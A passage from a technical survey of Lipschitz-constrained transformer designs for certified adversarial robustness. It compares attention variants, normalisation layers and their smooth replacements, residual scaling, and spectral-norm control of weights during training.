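The fixed learning rate favours L2 attention, since dot-product models with more than 10 layers could not train at that rate. The extra computation is small. For five-layer models, one pass over the training data took 110 seconds with dot products, 108 with tied L2 attention and 127 with the division. The models were small, and Kim and colleagues did not measure robustness to adversarial inputs.

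### Scoring tokens by angle

LipsFormer is an image classifier with a different attention layer. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, divide every query, key and value by approximately its own length:

q_i = W_Qᵀ x_i / √(‖W_Qᵀ x_i‖² + ε)

and likewise for k_i and v_i. The output is

ν · softmax(τ Q Kᵀ) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the rescaled vectors, and τ and ν are fixed or learned numbers. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the design is called scaled cosine similarity attention. Large tokens no longer produce large scores, because every score lies between −τ and τ.

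The small positive constant ε is needed because dividing by the length alone has an unbounded slope near zero. Two queries of length 0.001 that point in opposite directions are 0.002 apart, but after division they are 2 apart, which is 1,000 times as far. This factor grows without limit as the queries get shorter, and at zero the result is undefined. Adding ε limits the factor to 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

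*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) points out that the official code sets ε to zero when normalising queries and keys, which may make any Lipschitz bound impossible. Such a small change in the code can remove the guarantee without affecting ordinary accuracy, because trained networks may rarely produce queries close enough to zero for ε to matter.

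With ε above zero, Qi and colleagues prove the Euclidean bound

(2ν/√ε) · [n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + n‖W_V‖].

If the three spectral norms, ν and τ all equal 1, this bound is about 78,000/√ε for n = 197 tokens. It grows like n² only because of how it was proved. We can concatenate each token's rescaled query, key and value into one vector with norm at most √3. The layer is then dot-product attention on bounded tokens, so the bound of Yudin and colleagues applies. Multiplying that bound by the Lipschitz constant of the rescaling step gives about 170/√ε for the same settings, and the result grows only like √n. This is still far above the L2 figure unless ε is large.

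Bounded scores also limit how selectively a token can attend. Attention is most selective when one score is τ and all the others are −τ. With τ = 1 and 197 tokens, the highest-scoring token then gets only 3.6% of the weight, compared with 0.5% if all weights were equal. Giving it 90% requires a τ of about 3.7. Raising τ allows more selective attention but also increases the Lipschitz bound.

### LipsFormer's results

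Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training rather than certificates. Transformers usually need a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero at the start of training, but LipsFormer trains without one. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smallest LipsFormer based on the CSwin transformer reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for CSwin. The largest reached 84.6%, compared with 84.2% for CSwin.

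Shorter training runs compared the attention layers inside the same network. Cosine attention reached 81.6% and L2 attention 81.3%, while training with dot-product attention diverged. Dot-product attention can still train successfully, as it does in the competing transformers, which use warm-up and standard normalisation. LipsFormer also replaces LayerNorm with a linear layer named CenterNorm, scales down its residual branches and adds convolutions. Removing the convolutions lowered accuracy to 80.7%, so the higher ImageNet scores do not come from the attention layer alone.

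The accuracy figures also don't show how much accuracy a model loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. Qi and colleagues set the spectral norms to 1 at the start of training but then let the weights change freely, so their bound for the whole network applies to the untrained model. They note that one could constrain the scaling parameters throughout training, but they did not do so for the models they report.

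### Rescaling the scores of a whole sequence

*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021), by Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, introduces LipschitzNorm, which normalises the attention scores so that large inputs cannot make the softmax arbitrarily steep. They developed it for graph neural networks, in which a node collects information from its neighbours. Qi and colleagues cite the method alongside L2 attention as a more stable design.

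The tokens 0, t and −t show why such a normalisation can work. Dividing every score by t², the square of the largest token, reduces the variance term in the first output's slope from 2t²/3 to 2/3. Adding the direct term of 1/3 gives a slope of 1 for every t. More generally, if the divisor grows with the square of the token size, multiplying all the tokens by ten leaves the attention weights unchanged and multiplies the output by ten, so the slope stays the same. A full bound must also account for changes in the divisor, because an attacker can move the token that determines it.

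Dividing all the scores by the same number keeps the relative lengths of the token vectors, which cosine attention discards. But it also lets one token affect the scores among all the others. If one token vector is ten times as long as the rest, dividing by its squared length leaves the scores among the remaining tokens no larger than 1/100 in absolute value. The attention weights among those tokens become nearly equal, whatever the tokens contain. An attacker who can add one very long token vector could exploit this, although a limit on the size of the perturbation also limits the damage.

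### One-Lipschitz Self-Attention

The designs so far came from work on invertible networks or stable training. In *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) built an attention layer specifically for certification. They make all its linear operations orthogonal, so multiplying by a weight matrix does not stretch distances. They then bound the layer's Lipschitz constant using a weighted sum of the Lipschitz constants of the individual softmax elements.

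Orthogonal weight matrices alone cannot guarantee a bounded Lipschitz constant. In the three-token example, every weight matrix is the number 1, which is orthogonal, yet the slope still grows like t². The guarantee also requires control over the softmax weights.

Xu and colleagues tested the design on text. Their certificates cover changes to the vectors that represent the words, measured by Euclidean distance. They compared their certified radii with those of the best earlier method for transformers, using the same word vectors for both.

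| Task and model | Earlier method | One-Lipschitz Self-Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 3 layers | 0.061 | 1.733 |
| SST film-review sentences, 3 layers | 0.110 | 0.979 |
| QQP question pairs, classifier on top of BERT | 0.071 | 0.368 |

The radius grew by a factor of about 28 on Yelp, 9 on SST and 5 on QQP. Like other Lipschitz certificates, these are deterministic and take little computation. Xu and colleagues report that the advantage over earlier methods is greatest in models with several layers.

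Whether a radius of 1.733 is large depends on the word vectors. Doubling every vector would double the radius without making it harder to change the prediction by replacing a word. To rule out a harmful replacement, the radius must exceed the distance between the two words' vectors, or the combined distance if several words are replaced. Radii for different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. They should also be considered alongside accuracy.

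For QQP, the new transformer is a classifier on top of a pretrained BERT. Its certificate covers changes to the vectors it receives from BERT. Covering changes to BERT's input would also require a bound for BERT, which uses dot-product attention.

### Dividing by d instead of √d

A much smaller change keeps the dot product and divides it by a larger number:

softmax(Q Kᵀ / d) V

Standard attention divides the dot product of a query and a key by √d because, if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d and a typical size of √d. But training can make a query and a key point in the same direction, and their dot product is then about d. Dividing by d instead of √d keeps even this score near 1.

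The guarantee uses the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, a vector's Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. Newhouse and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Large and colleagues that this attention layer is 1-Lipschitz as a function of its queries, keys and values if none of them has an RMS norm above 1. A self-attention layer computes all three from the same tokens, so a change in the input can affect all three, and the design multiplies the output by 1/3 to compensate.

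The condition on the norms is necessary. In the three-token example d is 1, so dividing by d changes nothing and the slope is still unbounded. For vectors with norms above 1, the larger bound in the previous section applies, and a certificate requires a proved limit on activations at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues get one by capping the RMS norm of the word vectors at 1 and using the weight norms to calculate how much each later layer can increase it. Since every text enters the network as a sequence of these vectors, the limits hold for all texts, but they grow from layer to layer when the weights are large.

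The bound contains no √n because it measures a change to the sequence by the largest change to any token. In the Euclidean worst case, all n tokens copy a change in one token, but the largest change per token stays the same. A Euclidean perturbation of length r moves no token by more than r. For the many classifiers that compute their prediction from one token or the average of all tokens, the bound therefore also gives a certificate against Euclidean perturbations, with no factor of √n.

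When all norms are at most 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, as in cosine attention with τ = 1. This limits selectivity in the same way, so with 197 tokens, no token can get more than 3.6% of the attention weight. Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy with the norms held at 1, so they had to allow larger norms.

### Limiting how much weight a token receives

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) removes the √n factor in the Euclidean norm itself by using Sinkhorn attention, an existing design that makes the attention matrix doubly stochastic, so that its columns as well as its rows sum to one. The usual method is to rescale the rows and columns in turn until both sums are close to one.

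A doubly stochastic matrix rules out the √n worst case, because the total weight that any token receives is 1. Averaging tokens with fixed weights of this kind never increases the Euclidean distance between two sequences. The weights still depend on the tokens, so Pethick also normalises the input and limits the weight matrices. The resulting bound is

(1 + 2B · e^(4B)) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖,

where W_O is the output matrix and B accounts for the effect of the input on the attention weights. The number of tokens does not appear. The factor in brackets is about 1.3 for B = 0.1 but about 110 for B = 1, so the bound is useful only when the attention weights respond weakly to the input.

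Doubly stochastic weights don't suit ordinary text generation. With causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. Its column then already sums to 1, so the second token cannot attend to it and must also give itself a weight of 1. The same holds for every later token, so no information moves between tokens. Image classifiers and other models without causal masking do not have this problem.

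Pethick aimed to train models that apply one block repeatedly, which can become unstable if the block stretches distances. The paper measures certified radii, but only for a feed-forward block on an artificial classification task.

### Attention as a gradient-descent step

The designs above bound only the attention layer, and a residual connection around even a 1-Lipschitz layer can raise the constant to 2. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, avoid this by designing the attention layer and the residual connection as one operation:

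x → x − η · Σ_j p_j A y_j, where p_j ∝ exp(x · A y_j)

Here x is the token being updated, the y_j are the tokens it attends to, and η is a positive step size. The same matrix A determines both the scores and the values, and the layer subtracts the weighted average instead of adding it.

The weighted average is the gradient with respect to x of the function

λ(x) = log[(1/n) · Σ_j exp(x · A y_j)].

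The layer therefore takes one step of gradient descent on λ. This function is convex, meaning it does not curve downwards in any direction. If two points each take a sufficiently short gradient step on a convex function, they do not move further apart.

How short the step must be depends on the curvature. The matrix of second derivatives of λ is the covariance of the vectors A y_j under the attention weights, the same kind of quantity that makes the slope of ordinary attention unbounded. Here it is multiplied by −η and added to the 1 from the residual connection. If S is the largest possible length of A y over all tokens y that can reach the layer, the covariance stretches no vector by more than S². With

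η ≤ 2/S²,

the update multiplies small changes in x by factors between −1 and 1, so it is 1-Lipschitz in x.

For example, suppose x = 0 attends to two tokens at t and −t, with A = 1. The variance is t² and S is t. Ordinary attention with a residual connection has a slope of 1 + t² with respect to x. The gradient step has a slope of 1 − ηt², which lies between −1 and 1 for every permitted step size. But at t = 100, the step size can be at most 0.0002.

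The step-size condition makes the guarantee depend on the input domain, because one must know S to choose η, and S depends on the range of tokens that earlier layers can produce. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that this range is hard to estimate precisely and that S may be hard to certify in practice. Overestimating S by a factor of 10 reduces the permitted step size by a factor of 100. The attention update can move a token by at most 2/S, so a cautiously high estimate of S leaves the layer with little effect.

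The constant of 1 also applies only to changes in x while all the y_j stay fixed. An adversarial change to an image usually alters many patches, and therefore also the tokens that x attends to. Even changing a single token alters both x and one of the y_j if that token attends to itself. Dividing a margin by √2 · 1 would therefore not give a valid certified radius for an image. Furuya and colleagues prove that the output has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the y_j too, but they give no numerical value for this constant, which depends on the domain and, for a deep network, on the number of layers.

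They measure changes in the y_j with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that the tokens in one collection must move to match the other under the best pairing. Moving one of n tokens by ε changes this distance by at most ε/n, so their analysis can cover any number of tokens. Their paper is theoretical, and its main theorem is about which functions such networks can approximate.

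They also cite *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that starts from the same idea but replaces the ordinary gradient step with a proximal step. A proximal step uses the gradient at the point where the step ends, rather than where it starts. For a convex function, this step is 1-Lipschitz for every positive step size, so it does not need an estimate of S. Finding the end point generally means solving an equation, which adds computation to every layer.

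### The designs compared

The table includes dot-product attention on bounded tokens, for which Castin and colleagues proved the √n rate. The third column refers to the Euclidean norm unless otherwise stated.

| Attention | Where the bound holds | Growth with n tokens | Used for certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | Tokens of bounded length | √n | No certified radii from this bound |
| L2, tied | All inputs | √n · log n | No |
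| Scaled cosine | All inputs if ε is above zero, but LipsFormer does not limit the weights after initialisation | n² in the published bound, √n in the calculation above | No |
| LipschitzNorm | All inputs | Depends on the divisor | No |
| One-Lipschitz Self-Attention | 1-Lipschitz by design | None | Yes, for changes to word vectors |
| Dot-product divided by d | Queries, keys and values of bounded RMS norm | None when measured by the largest token change, up to √n in the Euclidean norm | No |
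| Sinkhorn | Normalised inputs | None | No |
| Gradient-descent step | Bounded inputs, with a constant of 1 only for the token being updated | None for that token | No |

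## Normalisation layers and their smooth replacements

Several of the attention bounds in the previous section hold only for tokens of limited size. In a standard transformer, normalisation layers limit token size by dividing each token by its own size or spread, which makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite. But this divisor can be close to zero, so the normalisation layers themselves have a very large Lipschitz constant.

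### Where LayerNorm and RMSNorm are singular

LayerNorm takes a token x with d features, subtracts the mean μ of those features and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each feature by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β.

RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides the features by their root mean square without first subtracting the mean. It is undefined only when a token's features are all zero, whereas LayerNorm is undefined whenever they are all equal, because their standard deviation is then zero.

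With unit gain and no bias, LayerNorm turns a token with two features into (1, −1) if the first feature is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is. The tokens (5.001, 5) and (5, 5.001) are about 0.0014 apart, but their outputs are 2.83 apart, 2,000 times as far. Bringing the two features closer together increases this factor without limit. Qi and colleagues removed LayerNorm from LipsFormer for this reason.

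Real implementations divide by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁵. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves that the Lipschitz constant of LayerNorm is then at most

max|γ| / √ε.

The bound follows from what LayerNorm does to a very small change in a token. LayerNorm removes the part of the change that shifts all features equally, shrinks the part along the centred token, and divides the result by √(σ² + ε). The first two operations cannot lengthen the change, and the divisor is never below √ε. The same argument works for RMSNorm. If all the gains are equal, the bound is exact, because a token whose features are all equal reaches it.

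With unit gain and ε = 10⁻⁵, the constant is about 316. In the two-feature example, the factor falls from 2,000 to 312. A transformer with 12 blocks usually has at least 24 normalisation layers, and 24 factors of 316 multiply to about 10⁶⁰. This product is a valid but very pessimistic bound, because it assumes that a token's features are nearly equal at all 24 layers.

### Bounded inputs for attention

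LayerNorm limits the size of each token. Emadi shows that the RMS norm of its output is at most max|γ| + max|β|, however large the input is.

Transformers place the normalisation in one of two positions. Pre-LN designs normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward layer and leave the residual connection untouched. Post-LN designs, including the original transformer, normalise the sum after the residual connection. Emadi bounds the constant of a whole block in both cases:

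pre-LN: (1 + L_LN · L_att) · (1 + L_LN · L_ff)

post-LN: L_LN² · (1 + L_att) · (1 + L_ff)

Here L_LN, L_att and L_ff are bounds for LayerNorm, for attention on tokens of the permitted size, and for the feed-forward layer. The post-LN bound does not cover the first block, because its input has not yet passed through a LayerNorm. In both bounds, the size of a change is the largest RMS change to any token, so the bounds do not grow with sequence length.

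Emadi's formula gives L_att = 2,316 for a block with 768 features, 12 heads of 64 dimensions, unit gains, no biases and every weight matrix at spectral norm 1. If L_ff is 1, the bound is about 2.3 × 10⁸ for the pre-LN block and 4.6 × 10⁸ for the post-LN block. If LayerNorm had a Lipschitz constant of 1, both bounds would be 4,634. LayerNorm therefore increases the bound for a single block by a factor of about 50,000 with pre-LN and 100,000 with post-LN.

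The attention term assumes that the softmax is at its most sensitive, which might seem too cautious for trained models, where attention concentrates on a few tokens. Emadi derives the exact sensitivity of one row of attention weights, measured as the total weight that moves when every score can change by a given amount. It is proportional to

4 · p(S) · (1 − p(S)),

where S is the group of tokens whose combined weight p(S) comes closest to one half. The factor is 1 if some group holds exactly half the weight, and 0 only if a single token holds all of it. In three pre-LN language models with 774 million parameters, the average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 over the first 2,000 training steps. The median factor nevertheless stayed above 0.99 in every layer that Emadi sampled. Some rows were much less sensitive, but the bound depends on the most sensitive row, so they do not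 lower it.

The block bounds are a poor guide to how the two designs behave in practice. In the example above, the bounds differ only by a factor of two, yet all three pre-LN models trained normally and two of the three post-LN models stalled early at a high loss. Emadi also withdrew an earlier result on how stability scales with depth after reviewers found an error in its derivation.

### When normalisation shrinks changes

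Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion: normalisation reduces a network's Lipschitz constant, and the reduction is exponential in the number of normalisation layers. The argument starts from the same formula. At a token with standard deviation σ, LayerNorm with unit gain stretches small changes by at most

1 / √(σ² + ε).

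If σ is 10, the layer shrinks changes to a tenth of their size, so if σ were 10 at all 24 layers, normalisation would contribute a factor of 10⁻²⁴ instead of 10⁶⁰.

The reason for assuming large variance is that activations in networks without normalisation can grow exponentially with depth. In that case, normalisation cancels the growth from the weight matrices. For example, multiplying the weights before a LayerNorm by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the output barely changes unless σ is close to zero. The product rule does not account for this cancellation, so its bound becomes ten times larger.

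Than's argument explains well why normalised networks behave smoothly on ordinary data. But using the smaller factor in a certificate requires proving that σ cannot fall below a known value for any input within the radius.

### Proving that activations stay away from zero

Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025) prove in *ModHiFi* that if two vectors both have length at least r, scaling them to length 1 multiplies the distance between them by at most 1/r. Ordinary normalisation layers scale to an RMS norm of 1 instead, which raises the bound to √d/r, where d is the vectors' dimension. For LayerNorm, r is the minimum length after subtracting the mean.

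Kashyap and colleagues then measured the smallest vector length entering each normalisation layer in several trained models, using 100 samples from Alpaca, a collection of language-model instructions. The minimum was between 0.2 and 60 and tended to be larger in deeper layers. At a width of 768 with unit gain, a length of 0.2 gives a Lipschitz constant of about 139, and a length of 60 gives about 0.46. They conclude that well-trained transformers are Lipschitz, contrary to earlier claims. The measurement supports their purpose of deciding which parts of a network can be removed, but 100 ordinary samples cannot support a robustness certificate. Their result also covers only the normalisation layers, whereas the proof that transformers lack a global Lipschitz constant concerns attention.

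Other theoretical work assumes a minimum length. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* and call it idealised. Alternatively, they assume a stabilising constant like ε, which makes their bounds depend on its size.

A proof could treat each input separately. Suppose a token has standard deviation s at some layer, and the earlier layers provably move it by at most δ in RMS norm. Its standard deviation then stays at or above s − δ, because neither subtracting the mean nor measuring the spread can enlarge a change. If δ is smaller than s, LayerNorm with unit gain has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(s − δ) within that distance of the original token. With s = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 1.11 instead of 316.

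However, δ grows from layer to layer. If the next attention layer has a constant of 10, a change of 0.1 can become 0.1 + 10 × 0.11, or about 1.2, after the residual connection. The bound for the next LayerNorm is then guaranteed only if its tokens have a standard deviation above 1.2. Starting with a perturbation ten times smaller delays this failure by only one layer. The growth in token size that Kashyap and colleagues observed would help, because s would grow along with δ. But each input would still need its own local Lipschitz constant, which takes more computation than dividing a margin by one known number.

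Raising ε increases the smallest value LayerNorm can divide by. With ε = 1 and unit gain, its Lipschitz constant is 1. However, tokens whose variance is far below 1 stay small, so the layer no longer brings all tokens to a standard size.

### Subtracting the mean without dividing

The simplest replacement drops the division. CenterNorm, the layer that Qi and colleagues use in LipsFormer, is

γ · (d / (d − 1)) · (x − μ) + β.

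Subtracting the mean is a projection, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. The result is scaled by d/(d − 1), where d is the number of features, as a heuristic to compensate for the slight shrinkage that the subtraction causes. With unit gain, the layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore d/(d − 1), or 1.0013 for 768 features, and the constants of 24 such layers multiply to 1.03. These values hold for a trained network only if training also limits the gains.

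CenterNorm's output grows in proportion to its input, so it does not limit the size of a token, and dot-product attention after it would again have an unbounded slope. LipsFormer avoids this by using cosine attention, but the bound for that layer has its own factor of 1/√ε, so the problem has moved from the normalisation layer to attention.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much normalisation's division by the standard deviation reduces certified robustness. They certified small text classifiers by bound propagation, which computes upper and lower limits on every activation, layer by layer. This method handles the division poorly. If a feature can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 1 after the mean is subtracted, the lower limit on its square is zero. When many features have ranges that include zero, the lower limit on the standard deviation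 becomes tiny, so the upper limit on the output becomes huge.

The table compares classifiers trained with standard LayerNorm, with mean subtraction alone, and with no normalisation. It gives their clean accuracy and the average certified radius when an attacker may change the vector of one word. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction. This distance is an upper limit on the true radius.

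| Task and depth | Normalisation | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| | Mean subtraction | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| | Mean subtraction | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 |
| | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 |
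| | Mean subtraction | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 |
| | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 |
| | Mean subtraction | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.6 |
| | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.6 |

Without the division, the certified radius is 25 to 100 times larger, and accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. The last column suggests that the radii understate the difference. Harmful words are at least about 15 times further away in the models with standard LayerNorm, probably because a LayerNorm directly after the word vectors removes their scale and lets training spread them out. The certificate for the one-layer Yelp model covers about 0.1% of this distance with standard LayerNorm and 48% with mean subtraction.

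These results show that the division makes certificates loose, but not whether it makes the network easier to fool. They come from about ten sentences per setting and from networks with one or two layers, which trained equally well without normalisation. Deep transformers usually fail to train if normalisation is removed without other changes.

### Fixed statistics

Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) divides each feature by a standard deviation that it computes across many training examples. After training, these standard deviations are fixed numbers, so the layer only multiplies each feature by a constant and adds another constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

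|γ_k| / √(σ_k² + ε)

over the features k, where σ_k is the stored standard deviation of feature k. Kashyap and colleagues use this value for convolutional networks. Than instead gives the Euclidean length of the vector of all these factors, which is unnecessarily large. For 768 features with unit gain and unit variance, it gives about 28, although the layer leaves every distance unchanged.

After training, BatchNorm's divisor does not depend on the input, so an attacker cannot push it toward zero. A feature that hardly varied in training is still multiplied by a large factor, but that factor is known. Like CenterNorm, BatchNorm does not limit the size of an unusual token. It also suits transformers less well, because their activation statistics differ greatly between tokens and a single stored value is used for all of them.

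### Functions that level off

Dynamic Tanh limits the size of its output without dividing by anything that depends on the input. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, arrived at it by plotting the inputs and outputs of LayerNorm in trained models for images and speech. For any one token, LayerNorm is a straight line with slope 1/σ. Tokens with extreme values have a large σ and therefore a shallow line. In the deeper layers, the lines for all the tokens together formed an S-shaped curve, nearly straight for about 99% of the values and flattened at the extremes. The hyperbolic tangent has this shape, so they replaced each normalisation layer with

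γ · tanh(αx) + β,

applied to every feature separately, where α is one learned number per layer.

The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant of Dynamic Tanh is α · max|γ|. Each output feature lies within |γ| of β, which gives attention the same limit on token size as LayerNorm does. Zhu and colleagues found that α closely tracks the reciprocal of the standard deviation of all the activations entering the layer. With equal gains, Dynamic Tanh's steepest slope is therefore roughly LayerNorm's slope at a typical token.

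In the earlier block with 768 features, replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh at α = 0.5, the usual starting value, lowers the pre-LN bound from 2.3 × 10⁸ to about 1,740. Nearly all of the remaining bound comes from attention, which still receives tokens of the same size. Training can raise α and γ, but both are known once it ends, so computing the constant requires no assumption about the input.

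Transformers with Dynamic Tanh are about as accurate as those with normalisation layers. On ImageNet, the base-size vision transformer reached 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with LayerNorm, and the large one reached 83.6% and 83.1%. Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Their final loss was at most 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm, and average scores on 15 tasks were identical. Language models need a carefully chosen starting value for α. In the attention layers, this value falls from 0.8 at 7 billion parameters to 0.2 at 70 billion. Dynamic Tanh also did not work well as a replacement for BatchNorm in classic convolutional networks.

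In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched a large set of similar functions and found one that performs better. Their layer, Derf, replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where erf is a rescaled version of the cumulative normal distribution and s is a learned shift. The steepest slope of erf is 2/√π, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is about 1.13 · α · max|γ|. The base-size vision transformer reached 82.8% on ImageNet with Derf, which also beat LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh at generating images and classifying DNA sequences. Models with Derf had a higher training loss than the normalised models, so the gain comes from better generalisation.

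Chen and colleagues also tested which features of the curve matter. A straight line failed to train, but a straight line clipped at ±1 reached 82.2% accuracy. Mixing 10% of a straight line into erf lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 82.3%, and mixing in 50% made training fail. Bounded output therefore helps ordinary training as well as certification. Widening a flat region around zero lowered accuracy and eventually made training fail, so the function also has to respond to small inputs. This limits how far one could lower the Lipschitz constant by flattening the curve, because tanh and erf are steepest at zero.

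The methods in both papers were designed for accuracy and speed, and α and γ can grow freely during training. A network built for certification would need a loss term or a hard limit to keep them small, and its accuracy may then fall below the reported figures.

### Removing normalisation altogether

A network without normalisation layers avoids their Lipschitz constants, provided it can still be trained. Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of training such networks on ImageNet. Fixup and SkipInit set the initial weights so that activations and gradients start small. A third method, σReparam, controls the spectral norms of the weight matrices throughout training. Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method, so the figure for the base-size model with Dynamic Tanh is higher than the one given above.

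| Method | Base-size model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Fixup | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| SkipInit | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| σReparam | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 82.8% | 83.6% |

Training without normalisation lowers performance by at least five percentage points if it relies only on careful initialisation, but causes almost no loss if the weights are controlled throughout. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2024 method by Heimersheim for removing normalisation after training, which takes LayerNorm out of a pretrained transformer one layer at a time and fine-tunes the model after each removal.

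Without normalisation, a transformer needs limits on its input vectors and weights to bound both the size of the tokens entering attention and how much each layer stretches a perturbation.

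## How the bound grows with depth, and training under a fixed bound

Every residual connection raises a transformer's Lipschitz bound, so a deep transformer can still have a large bound when its weights are small. Suppose weight limits make each attention and feed-forward layer f 1-Lipschitz. With the residual connection, the layer's output becomes x + f(x), which has a bound of 2. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual connections, so the product rule gives a bound of 2²⁴, or about 1.7 × 10⁷. At that bound, the margin of 2.8 from the earlier example gives a certified radius of about 10⁻⁷.

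A layer that computes x + f(x) doubles distances if f returns its input unchanged, since the sum is 2x. If f returns −x, the sum is always zero, but the bound is still 2. In between, a change in f(x) may be as long as the change in x and at right angles to it. The layer then stretches the change by a factor of √2, and 24 such layers stretch it by a factor of 4,096. The product rule uses only the constant of f, so its bound must cover the worst direction at every layer.

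### Weighting the residual connections

Dividing each layer's output by the number of residual connections slows this growth. With x + f(x)/24, each connection has a bound of 1 + 1/24, and the 24 bounds multiply to about 2.7. Adding more layers hardly raises the total, because (1 + 1/N)^N stays below 2.72 for every N.

Large and colleagues went further in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) and replaced the sum with a weighted average:

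(23/24) · x + (1/24) · f(x).

The two weights add up to 1, so the connection is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is, and a stack of any depth keeps a bound of 1.

Both changes weaken the layers. A layer needs an output 24 times as large to have the same effect as before, and the weights that produce such an output raise the bound again. If every f has constant L, the bound for the x + f(x)/24 version is (1 + L/24)²⁴, which is about 4,300 for L = 10 and back to 1.7 × 10⁷ for L = 24. The weighted average also shrinks the running result at every step. After 24 connections, only 36% of the original token vector is left on the direct path, so the layers must use some of their capacity to copy it.

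If the network learns the weights on its residual branches, training can undo their initial scaling. LipsFormer initializes each branch weight to one over the number of residual connections. In a LipsFormer language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained, the largest branch weights ended at about 0.5 for attention and 0.15 for feed-forward layers.

Furuya and colleagues avoid averaging altogether. Their feed-forward layer computes

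x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

which, like their attention layer, is one gradient-descent step on a convex function. It is 1-Lipschitz if the step size τ is at most 2/‖W‖². With W = 1 and b = 0, for example, the slope is 1 for negative x and 1 − τ for positive x, which never leaves the range from −1 to 1. In exchange, one matrix has to do the work of two, and a large W forces a small step.

### Keeping the weight matrices small

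An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, normally does not limit a matrix's spectral norm. Training under a fixed bound therefore needs an extra operation that brings the norm back down. The common methods differ greatly in what they do to the smaller singular values. The table shows how each method changes a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.2 when the target norm is 1.

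| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step of 1% | 3.96, 0.99, 0.198 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Orthogonal projection | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hard cap | 1, 1, 0.2 |

Weight decay multiplies the whole matrix by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. This takes little compute, but it shrinks the weights towards zero rather than towards a chosen limit. Spectral normalisation estimates the largest singular value by power iteration and rescales the whole matrix to bring that value to the target, so a single large singular value causes all the others to shrink too.

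Orthogonal projection makes every singular value equal. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a blog post on designing optimisers around such constraints, explains the benefit, which is that the matrix neither enlarges nor shrinks its input. It also cannot learn to ignore a direction, unless it has fewer outputs than inputs. The post describes a training method that moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of leaving it and projecting back. In a very small test on CIFAR-10, this method was more accurate than standard training but took longer per step.

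Capping changes only the singular values above the limit. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) does this in language-model training by computing all the singular values after an update, which is slow on graphics cards. Newhouse and colleagues use matrix multiplications instead. The product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, but its singular values are cubed, so a polynomial in W can change all the singular values at once. Their soft cap applies x − αx³ to each singular value, then x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, it lowers a singular value of 2 to 1.37 and a value of 1 to 0.97, and leaves 0.1 almost unchanged.

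### Why Muon makes hard limits possible

None of the gradual methods can guarantee a limit if a single update can exceed it by an arbitrarily large amount. AdamW, the standard optimiser for transformers, changes each entry of a matrix by roughly the learning rate η. In a 768 × 768 matrix, these changes can combine into an update with a spectral norm of roughly 768η.

Muon, a newer optimiser, handles each gradient as a matrix. It averages the gradient over recent steps, sets all the singular values of the result to 1 and multiplies by η. Every update then has a spectral norm of about η, whatever the gradient was. If weight decay also multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, one step gives

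‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ) · ‖W‖ + η.

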